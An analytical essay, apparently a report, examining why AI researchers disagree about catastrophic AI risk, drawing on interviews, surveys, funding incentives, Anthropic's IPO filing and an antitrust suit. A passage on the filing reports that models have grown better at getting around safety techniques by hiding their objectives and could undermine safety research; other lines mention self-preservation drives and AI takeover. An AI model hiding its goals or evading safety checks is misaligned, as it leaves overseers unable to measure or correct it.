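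Russell was a party to the dispute and called the other side's position "denial". He listed some of the weakest arguments he had heard from well-known researchers, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. When intelligent people accept such a bad argument, it is reasonable to suspect that they like its conclusion. But Russell did not say who had made this argument, and he was free to choose the worst examples.

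### Bengio on looking the other way

Bengio has given the most detailed first-hand evidence. He began an August 2023 essay by correcting the claim in a BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had told the BBC only that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around bringing something good to society. He explained that accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his own work, and that people tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. After reading Russell's book in 2019, he had continued to feel good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

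Bengio gave a stronger version of this explanation in January 2026, when he called the process "motivated cognition" and said that people "don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" if those thoughts threaten their idea of who they are (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He said he had viewed his own research that way until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future.

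Bengio was admitting a fault, which makes his testimony more believable. But he was describing a state of mind he had since abandoned, and people who change their views can easily remember the old one as blindness. The record from the time doesn't quite match what he said in 2026. In his 2019 exchange with LeCun and Russell, he was already asking for more research on the danger, so he had evidently allowed himself to consider it. His 2023 account of looking the other way fits the record better.

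The 2023 essay also lists the reasons he had at the time. He expected human-level AI to be far off, found the systems in his laboratory too incompetent to feel threatening, and thought it would be hard to design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. These were respectable reasons, and when ChatGPT and GPT-4 undermined them he changed his mind within months, although the conclusion must have been more painful once the danger seemed close. If protecting his self-image had been the main obstacle, better software would not have removed it. It would be fairer to his account to say that discomfort made him slower to examine reassuring arguments but did not stop him from noticing when they failed.

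Bengio thinks something similar is true of other people. In July 2024 he wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that many arguments for not worrying were just the intuitions of people who felt certain. He may be right, but an intuition can come from experience as well as from fear. He relies on this himself later in the essay, when he defends the 5% survey median as a useful signal because experts' intuitions can be valuable.

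### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates put the arguments to 97 people in machine learning in interviews. Of these, 92 were chosen from people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes how, for an early batch, Gates emailed strangers, paid them for a Zoom conversation of 40 to 60 minutes, and got their agreement to share anonymised transcripts. Of all 97 interviewees, 38 were doctoral students and only three were full professors, so the interviews show little about the eminent researchers whom newspapers quote.

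Gates asked the researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five called it valid at some point in the conversation and 40 did not. The objectors often gave engineering reasons. They expected developers to solve such problems in the normal course of work, catch them in testing, or choose better objectives. Others said that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either. None of the common objections concerned AI's reputation, though people rarely cite that concern and may not recognise it in themselves.

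The answers by specialism are more useful for testing defensiveness. More than 60% of specialists in reinforcement learning accepted the argument, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision or language. Defensiveness would have produced the opposite pattern, because the argument describes a failure of the method that reinforcement learning specialists use, which is to train systems to maximise a reward. They often see systems earn a reward in ways nobody wanted, which probably makes the argument easier to believe.

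This pattern is only suggestive because the groups were small and the analysts sorted people only roughly. Most deep learning researchers rejected the argument when the analysts grouped people by how they described their work in the interview, but 65% accepted it when the analysts used websites and Google Scholar profiles.

About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty people who had not heard of alignment found the argument valid. The totals imply that this was roughly 53% of those new to the term, compared with 63% of those who knew it. Five or six months later, 51% of follow-up participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They were answering the project that had paid them, and there was no comparison group.

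### Field's survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked more closely at what researchers know. Field turned the main objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts into nine statements and emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors. Of these, 111 (about 10%) answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

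| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser) | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many respondents may also have known the idea without the name. Just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. The gaps in knowledge extended beyond safety, since 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

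Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, many sceptics are uninformed rather than defensive, unless they avoid the subject because it makes them uncomfortable.

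But people who are already worried also read more about the risk, and that would produce the same correlation. The safety researchers, for example, averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored two points above everyone else on familiarity, this small group alone could produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the rest.

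Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate the two readings. Each respondent rated the nine statements before and after reading a short, randomly chosen passage. Three of the passages were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. If learning the arguments raises concern, the warnings should have raised it more than the article did. Concern rose slightly overall, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

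That gives slight support to the idea that concern comes first. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. People also learn little from five minutes with an excerpt. An hour of conversation with someone who can answer objections, as in Gates's interviews, may do more. Field thinks respondents may have been defensive. Someone who had already considered and rejected an argument would also be unmoved by reading it again.

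A more conclusive test would be to follow doctoral students from the start of their training and ask them every year how worried they were and what they had read. If the reading usually came before the worry, Field's explanation would be much more plausible.

### How identity can favour alarm

Safety researchers have an identity to protect too. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* explains how their community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Someone who found a job and most of their friends in that community would lose a lot by deciding the danger was tiny. Members may also treat one another's worry as evidence. Lichtenberg describes an "information cascade", in which people who see many others endorse a belief copy the group instead of using their own judgment.

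The AI safety community also draws boundaries around its field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that its members often treat research on bias, misinformation or concentrated power as marginal, although all of it is meant to prevent harm from AI. According to *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), tying safety to extinction may exclude people who work on safety from other angles and lead those who doubt forecasts of extinction to resist safety measures. Some hostility to talk of extinction may therefore come from researchers who feel that others have dismissed their safety work.

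Warning of danger can also make a person's work seem very important, since anyone who believes their research could end the world must also believe that it matters more than almost anyone else's. This could apply to Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the methods they now fear, though Bengio clearly also found the thought painful. Status does not explain well why people took up safety research in its early years, when it brought more mockery than prestige, but it may better explain why they stay worried or why newcomers join.

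Bengio's most recent change of mind could reflect motivated cognition or its absence. He told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year because of research at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025. His team wants to build a "Scientist AI" that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. Three years earlier he had felt desperate, and now he was confident that his own project had found a solution. By his own theory, that confidence should arouse some suspicion. But he also became less alarmed after making the danger his public cause, and he acknowledged that few others who focus on catastrophic risk shared his confidence.

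### Telling defensiveness from disagreement

Many sceptics gave reasons that make sense without a psychological explanation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that any program smart enough to subvert society in pursuit of a goal people had set would also understand that it was causing them problems. Russell answered that the program might understand this and carry on, because its goal gave those problems no weight. A reader can find Russell's argument stronger and still see no sign that Brooks was protecting a personal or professional interest.

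However, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any publications that develop the sceptical case rigorously, and took its arguments from the popular media instead. One exception it mentions is a 2022 paper by Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller, who had run the early expert survey with Bostrom. The shortage could mean that the case is weak, or that academics who consider a danger imaginary prefer to write about something else.

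Scientists also differ in how much evidence they want before they act on a claim. A commenter in the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes a "hard-nosed lab scientist with little patience for philosophy" and objects to treating such people as if they accepted the worried view of the world and then made bad choices given that view. A researcher like that might write 10% on a survey form because it asks for a number, then go back to work without deceiving themselves.

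An experiment could distinguish high standards from defensiveness. Surveyors could give AI researchers two arguments of the same form and quality, one that AI research could cause a catastrophe and one that virus research could. A researcher with high standards should doubt both, while a defensive one would ask for more proof only about AI. Surveyors could give safety researchers two reassuring arguments instead, to see whether they are harder to reassure about AI than about viruses.

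Surveyors could also ask researchers to write down in advance what would change their minds. Hinton did this informally with his joke test, and he changed his view when a model passed it. A defensive researcher would be more likely to keep the conclusion and find a new reason for it. Ng's main reason for being unworried changed between 2015 and 2023. That is weak evidence that he was being defensive, because a person can have two good reasons for a view and lose one of them. The evidence would be much stronger if he had said in 2015 that faster progress would make him worry.

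## Employers and funding as explanations

People who suspect that money affects what AI researchers say about catastrophe disagree about whether it discourages warnings or encourages them. Some think employers keep warnings quiet because warnings threaten sales, share prices and the company's position in court. Others think companies welcome warnings because warnings make their products look powerful and can lead to rules that hurt rivals. Neither view requires anyone to lie, since an employee may stay silent about a real fear and an executive may believe a warning that is also profitable.

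### Why an employer might want silence

A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals has an obvious reason not to want its scientists telling customers that a later version might kill people. If a model helps someone commit a serious crime and the victims sue, their lawyers could also use a post by one of the company's own safety researchers to argue that it knew of the danger. Investors who expect such lawsuits, or laws that delay the next model, will pay less for the company's shares.

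Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have reasoned along these lines in 2014. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, for support. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. The story shows that an executive thought talk of catastrophe was bad for business, but not that he influenced LeCun, who was making similar arguments publicly that year and may have come because he agreed.

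OpenAI used exit agreements that put departing employees' earned equity at risk to prevent them from criticizing the company. But a former employee could probably have kept predicting human extinction without breaking the agreement, as long as the prediction did not single out OpenAI. Employers may care less about general warnings than about specific accusations. That would explain why Hubinger could write, as an Anthropic employee, that AI might kill everyone, but not why he felt able to add that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which was a specific and damaging claim about his employer.

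### Why a company might want warnings

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues the opposite in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where executives of American cigarette companies gathered because they feared that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings, and other industries copied them. Nuclear companies, whose reactors really can cause catastrophes, always played the danger down.

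Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new way to draw attention away from present harm, by talking about a much larger future one. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, false information and deepfakes. Rules on those would have cost AI companies money. Discrimination looks minor next to extinction, and the companies can present themselves as the only ones able to control what they have built. He doubts that executives agreed on this in secret. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias.

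His main evidence is a change in official language. Neither an American government document from 2016 nor a European Commission one from 2021 listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the May extinction statement, then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence is suggestive, but it would look the same if she had acted for an unrelated reason, such as fear that European companies would fall behind.

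He also points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, including Musk, stopped work. But they had asked all the laboratories to stop together, so continuing after the others refused does not prove they were insincere. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign that letter.

The comparison with nuclear power is a problem for Kayser-Bril's argument. If advertising a catastrophe were good for business, nuclear companies would have had decades to find that out and do it. One could reply that AI differs because a machine that might overpower humanity must be very capable, whereas the risk of a meltdown doesn't make a reactor more attractive to buyers.

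Rules can also hurt smaller rivals. If testing and paperwork for a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. Altman's request for federal licensing in 2023 fits this pattern. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 a year later also fits in a way, since the bill would have applied to developers of the largest models and spared small developers. A company that simply disliked regulation would have opposed the bill too, but it would have had no reason to ask for licensing.

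Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar accusation in an academic journal. They write that influential figures such as Musk, Altman, Bostrom and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen spread alarmist claims about AI, and that these claims bring attention, political power and venture capital. Andreessen does not belong in this group, because he has publicly dismissed the idea that AI will kill people. The claim about venture capital is also background to their study, not a finding. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and found many bold claims with little support and little discussion of the power of large technology companies. These findings are a fair reason to doubt the papers, but they don't show who profited from them.

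### What the largest companies say

Most leaders of the largest technology companies play down the risk from AI, though we would expect them to give warnings if warnings were good for sales. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that people overhyped the idea of an AI overlord. Hardly anyone had more to gain from making AI sound powerful than Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. The company makes most of the chips used to train large models, and its value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Huang told a New Yorker writer that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven.

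This is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole promotes fear of extinction, but new laboratories may still have had a reason to do so. Microsoft and Nvidia already had customers, while a new laboratory in 2015 needed donors, scientists and attention, and talking about the fate of humanity could help with all three. Altman's language was strongest that year, when he was helping to found OpenAI, and became milder as the company grew. He may have exaggerated the danger while doing so was useful and stopped when it was not. He may equally have held a real fear that investors and lawyers gradually taught him not to mention, or he may have become more hopeful. It is impossible to tell which from his public remarks alone.

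### People who changed employer

Researchers who change jobs provide a rough test of these explanations. If employers suppress warnings, people should become blunter when they leave, whereas people who warn because they profit from it should become milder once they no longer profit.

| Person | Move | Public position around the move |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left Google, May 2023 | Called extinction "not inconceivable" while at Google; spoke more often and more bluntly afterwards |
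| Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | Criticised OpenAI's priorities as he left; supported SB 1047 that September |
| LeCun | Left Meta and founded his own AI company | Dismissed fears of extinction before and after |
| Christiano | Formerly in government; joined OpenAI's board, September 2026 | Warned of an irreversible loss of control in the week he joined |
| Coxon | Left Anthropic, September 2026 | Signed the mild July statement as an employee; warned that everyone might die as he left |

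Hinton's case best fits the suppression claim, since he said he left to speak freely, but he had also changed his mind about the technology that spring. Leike moved to a competitor, Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to object if he criticised OpenAI. He supported SB 1047 after Anthropic had moved towards favouring the bill. His case therefore shows what he was willing to say about a former employer, but not whether he would criticise a current one.

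LeCun was at least as dismissive of catastrophic risk after he left Meta as before, which is evidence against the idea that the company had kept him from voicing concern. But his new company also gives him a commercial interest in the subject, so he has had one continuously since 2013.

After joining OpenAI's board, Christiano still warned that most people could die. He had only just joined, so his warning is weak evidence of what he will feel able to say after a year on the board. A cynic could add that a company gains credibility by appointing someone well known for worrying about AI risk.

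Coxon answered the charge that his post was marketing by saying he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). This is a good answer as far as Anthropic is concerned, because he left before any of his equity there vested. He had worked much longer at OpenAI, which also pays people partly in equity, and he may still have owned some, but his post attacked OpenAI too.

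Three of the five (Hinton, Leike and Coxon) became blunter when they left. If each person had an even chance of becoming blunter for reasons unrelated to the employer, three or more of the five would do so half the time. The five are also known for what they said when they moved, while hundreds of people who changed jobs and kept talking about AI as before never made the news. Someone who is growing more worried is also more likely to leave, so the worry may cause both the move and the bluntness.

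A proper study would take everyone who joined or left a frontier company in a given period, compare their public statements in the year before and the year after the move, and do the same for colleagues who stayed. People who join would be as informative as people who leave. If employers suppress warnings, researchers should warn less often after arriving from a university, though few would announce the change publicly.

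### Industry and academic answers

Anonymous surveys can show whether researchers who work for companies hold different private beliefs from those who don't. In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability, 5%, both for extinction or similar disempowerment and for an extremely bad long-run outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the good outcomes.

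| Long-run outcome | Median, industry | Median, academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Working for a company does not seem to make much difference to what researchers believe about the worst case. Because the survey did not record what anyone said publicly, this result fits equally well with the simplest form of the suppression claim, in which employees privately agree with academics but say less in public, and with employers having no effect at all.

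People in industry were also less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people who had and had not replied, and found that industry workers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. For example, if 30% of those who did not reply worked in industry, about 18% of those who replied would have. Adding more industry researchers would not change the overall median as long as they answered like the ones already in the survey. Nobody can check that, and employees who worry about what their company would think may be the least likely to fill in a survey. "Industry" also covers any firm whose staff publish at these conferences, including many that will never train a frontier model.

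The UCL survey found more differences, mostly small. O'Donovan and colleagues report that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7%, against 4% in universities) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry, and almost none named environmental harm (0% against 2%). None of the reported differences concerns existential risk.

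Industry researchers complained about hype more than academics did, which is a little surprising if companies depend on exaggeration. But the category includes more than one kind of complaint. The team's example is a respondent who was tired of people who "overhype" AI and also of people who see it as evil, as if they lived in a science fiction film. The industry researchers could therefore have been complaining about Hinton's warnings or about their sales departments' claims.

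A question about training data tests researchers' loyalty to their employers more directly, because AI companies would save a great deal of money if they could use any text or image they found. 43% of researchers in firms said companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train on a work, compared with 47% in universities, a difference that was not statistically significant. Evidently, many industry researchers will take positions against their industry's interests when they answer anonymously.

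### Who pays for research

A researcher at a university may still depend on companies for grants, computing time, student internships and a future job. Most respondents to the UCL survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. One wrote that "only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs", the chips needed to train large models, and that this shut everyone else out of research. Another worried most that the leading edge of research was no longer in universities.

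Companies can influence academics through funding without censoring anyone. If a company gives a university laboratory free computing time to improve language models, the laboratory will publish papers on that subject, and its members may leave out catastrophe without ever deciding to. Such funding would more readily lead academics to say nothing about the danger than to dismiss it, and saying nothing was common before 2023. But this explanation is hard to test with existing surveys, because they group academics who have company money with those who don't. Surveyors could separate the two by asking respondents who pays for their research.

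Philanthropists who fear extinction create the opposite incentive. They fund research on preventing it, and the researchers would have trouble renewing their grants if the danger turned out to be tiny. Grant-makers can reply that anyone who takes a danger seriously has to pay someone to study it, and that cancer charities do the same without being suspected of making up the disease. This reply is only partly convincing, because doctors can count cancer patients, while the size of the risk from AI is a matter of judgment, and the people judging it often receive the grants.

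Grants to safety specialists cannot explain ESPAI's 5%, though, because respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median.

The survey itself had such funders. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that nobody would pay respondents to reduce bias and then add bias to please donors, but she admits that paying respondents is a visible way to reduce bias, so an organisation that only wanted to look unbiased could do it too. She adds that, as far as she has seen, the group weighed the benefit against the effort and did not think about funders much, though readers have only her word for this.

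O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object more to the organisation than to its donors. They note that a group focused on existential risk designed a survey that asks about extinction. The UCL team also had its own interests, since it began its project hoping to find ways of making AI research more democratic, and it concluded that researchers and the public should talk to each other more. Both teams published their questions and methods, so readers can judge the results without comparing the teams' motives.

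### What Anthropic told investors

In 2026 prospective shareholders became an important new audience, because two frontier companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published that month, Axios expected OpenAI to make its own filing public by the time Anthropic priced its shares.

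Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the organisation shared this concern. It gave no probability. The filing also contains more specific admissions:

- Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models.
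- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- A catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%) for SpaceX. Length is a poor measure of alarm, because the section also covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computers. According to the chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's section has 69,800 words, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not known for predicting catastrophe,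 has 50,400 in its own. Meta's had 15,600 when it first sold shares.

A company has a legal reason to write such warnings that has little to do with silencing staff or impressing customers. American law requires it to tell investors about important risks, and shareholders who lose money can sue if it left one out. After Hubinger publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have approved a filing that ignored the subject. The disclosure therefore shows that the company considered the risk serious enough to mention, and perhaps that its employees had made it hard to omit. Amodei's own figure, which Nolan gives as 10% to 25%, is stronger evidence of how likely the company's leaders think a catastrophe is.

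Critics who see the warnings as marketing can point to the founders' letter in the same filing. The founders wrote that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Ortutay observes that the company thus presents its own share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. In September Amodei had also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, a warning that an investor might well read as a reason to buy.

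Other parts of the filing suggest that caution costs Anthropic money. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled it a risk to national security. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could drive customers away however it ends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that, in a September draft, the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear and said it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh humanity's long-term good against shareholders' interests. Axios wrote that this might lead some investors to pay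 less for the shares.

Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could test the marketing claim by comparing the price just before and after an employee's warning, allowing for movements in the rest of the market. A rise would suggest that investors see the warning as advertising, and a fall would suggest that they see it as a threat. Nobody could run this test on the September posts, because the company had no public share price yet.

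The sale also changes how much an employee could lose by speaking out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* points out that these listings could make many of the companies' employees very wealthy. Suppose an employee and 1,000 colleagues each hold shares worth $5 million. A post that lowers the share price by 1% would cost its author $50,000 and the colleagues a total of $50 million. The author's friends at work might therefore discourage such a post even if managers did not.

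### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, making subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed within hours. The plaintiffs also cite the July employee statement, whose signers had described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

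American antitrust law allows a company to decide by itself to produce less, but generally forbids rivals from agreeing to do so. The plaintiffs accept that any of the four companies could slow down alone for safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that four executives who publicly praised the same idea had made an agreement. The July statement seems weak evidence of one, because its signers asked the government to act and did not promise to slow anything down.

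The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. He and Coxon agree that the companies should not make decisions about safety by themselves, though Coxon blamed competition for the danger and the plaintiffs want more competition.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. In the essay he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them, and he asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs argue that antitrust law forbids the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", and that a competitive market leaves room for responsibility and real progress.

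Whatever the court decides, the suit gives company lawyers a new reason to care what researchers sign. The plaintiffs have used a public statement by employees as evidence against their employers, so companies may tell staff to check with the legal department before signing another. That pressure would mainly affect proposals, because a call for all the companies to slow down together might be used as evidence of collusion, while a warning that AI may kill everyone doesn't help to prove it.
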